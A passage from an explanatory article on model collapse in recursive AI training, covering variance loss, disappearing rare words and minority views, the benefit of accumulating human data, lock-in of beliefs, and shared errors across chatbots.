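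A bell curve shows why. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to some data, draws 100 random numbers from it, fits a new curve to those numbers and repeats. The standard fit slightly underestimates the spread, because it measures distances from the sample's own average, and that average sits closer to the sample than the true one does. On average, each round keeps 99% of the variance:

expected share of variance left after 100 rounds = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

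A few chains with unusually high variance pull this average up, and a typical chain keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance corrects the underestimate, so the expected variance no longer falls. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in each chain still shrinks to zero eventually. The centre of the curve also drifts and then settles, usually in the wrong place, so random error becomes fixed.

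The same thing can happen to opinions. If 20% of the original texts take a minority view and each model in a chain copies the proportion in a random sample of the previous model's output, the share will drift until it reaches 0% or 100%, and then stay there. The view disappears in 80% of such chains and becomes the only view in the other 20%. This happens even though no round is biased in either direction and the average across all chains remains 20%.

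Rare items disappear first. In the simplified language model that Suresh and colleagues studied, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. The chance is about 82% for a word that occurs ten times, and survival is almost certain for one that occurs 100 times. For a bell curve, the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. Suresh and colleagues conclude that common words could take a very large number of rounds to disappear. An obscure fact that appears on only two or three web pages is much more likely to be lost.

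### What changes if developers keep the original data

Developers have little reason to throw away the human text they already have. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. In some series, they replaced the earlier data with each model's output, and the error on held-out stories rose from round to round. In others, they added each model's output to all the earlier data, and the error stayed level or fell.

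They also proved for a simple kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship, that the error has an upper limit if the data accumulate. The reason is that each new batch makes up a shrinking share of the total. If the first round adds one unit of squared error, the second adds a quarter, the third a ninth, and so on:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The sum never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many rounds there are. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds one unit, so the sum reaches 100 after 100 rounds.

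This convincingly answers the prediction that models will become useless, but some information can still be lost. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. The experiment with children's stories started from text written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it tested whether quality falls from that starting point, not whether the models preserved the variety of human writing.

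*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that regularly adding new human data also prevents collapse. New data has a further advantage over old text, which preserves old mistakes along with rare knowledge. A model trained mainly on an archive from before chatbots would avoid collapse but keep the archive's prejudices and outdated facts.

### Narrower answers and lock-in

People can also be part of the loop when they learn from chatbots and write about what they learn, and developers train new chatbots on that writing. Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this cycle could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones. They found the effect in simulations. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out.

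These drops are consistent with lock-in but have other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users or suit different tasks, and either could change what people write about. Conversations can also become more accurate as they become less diverse, for example when people stop repeating a debunked story.

Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured the variety of claims in 27 models' answers on 155 topics. Nearly all the models produced less variety than a basic web search. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones, but newer models produced more than older ones, which is the opposite of what would happen if a feedback loop were narrowing answers over time. Letting models look up documents also increased variety.

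Glickman and Sharot tested only one cycle of such a loop, and nobody has tracked a false belief through several generations of commercial chatbots and their users. Lock-in is therefore a plausible risk, but it has not been observed.

### What can undo a shared error

Retraining can remove an error for every user at once, which is an advantage of monoculture. But retraining helps only if the new data contain better evidence. As models improve, they seem to lose their distinctive errors and keep the shared ones, which would explain why Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models made the most similar mistakes.

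Live web search gives a model evidence newer than its training data, which is most useful for facts that change. It has helped less with forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, and web access improved their Brier score, a measure of squared error, by only 0.023. Search can also make a feedback loop faster, because a chatbot that reads a page written by another chatbot can repeat an error within hours, without any retraining.

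Competing companies may produce chatbots with similar faults because they train on much of the same web and aim for high scores on the same tests. There is still some reward for being different. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of forecasts from five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but leaving it out hurt the combined forecast more than leaving out any other model, because its forecasts were less like the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The study used only 113 questions, and the researchers work for a forecasting company that can profit from such differences. Most people use one chatbot at a time, so they don't benefit from how it would complement another.

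Public correction depends on somebody noticing the error, which is harder when models check each other's work. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Developers who use models as raters in preference training could pass on shared errors in the same way, and every automatic check would then approve them.

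People outside the loop can still catch such errors if they have evidence that did not come from a model, such as an election result or the diagnoses that exposed the fault in the hospital software. A shared error about last week's football results will soon be corrected, but one about the causes of a war or what an ethnic minority is like could last much longer, because there is no result to check it against.
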